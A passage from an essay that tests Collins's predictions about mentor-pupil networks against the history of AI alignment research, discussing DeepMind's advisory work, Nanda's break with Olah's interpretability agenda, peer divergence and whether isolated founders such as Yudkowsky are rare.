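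Google DeepMind's alignment group could help test this one. Shah and Farquhar report that the group advised over 70 outside projects in two years. Independent judges could compare those projects with ones by similar researchers who had read the group's papers but received no advice. The group presumably chose promising projects to advise, so the comparison would be convincing only if the group assigned some of its advice at random.

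One clear case supports the third prediction, that the most creative pupils break with their mentors. Nanda turned away from Olah's goal of complete reverse-engineering. Shah and Farquhar believe that his team's change of direction significantly influenced other interpretability researchers, though they are judging their own group's influence. Collins would expect a break to attract this kind of attention.

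The other confirmed pupils moved to new topics rather than rejecting a mentor's central claim. Bowman could study alignment without disagreeing with Manning about language. Collins's reason for expecting a break barely applies to him, because he and Manning were not competing for the same place in one debate. Of the confirmed ties, only Nanda's is between two people with established positions in alignment. A break in that one case fits Collins's prediction but is very little evidence.

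Researchers who were never master and pupil also come to disagree. Abram Demski, quoted in the Arb Research review, says that over a decade he saw partners begin with a common project and slowly diverge until they had "some deep disagreement in matters of taste". He adds that he and his colleagues later seemed to reach a shared position again. If peers diverge this often, a test would have to show that creative pupils break with their mentors more often than researchers break with anyone else.

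The fourth prediction, that isolated founders are rare, is the hardest to test with this roster. Someone who leads a team at a large company has colleagues almost by definition, so choosing team leaders excludes isolated founders in advance. Olah has no degree, but he was not isolated, since he had a mentor and able colleagues.

Yudkowsky, whom the roster omits, came closest to being an exception, though only in the years when he formed his approach. The field has had so few founders that even one near-exception is a large share of them. Determining whether such people are rare would require first listing the founders, including those whose organisations or ideas failed, and then checking whom each of them knew.
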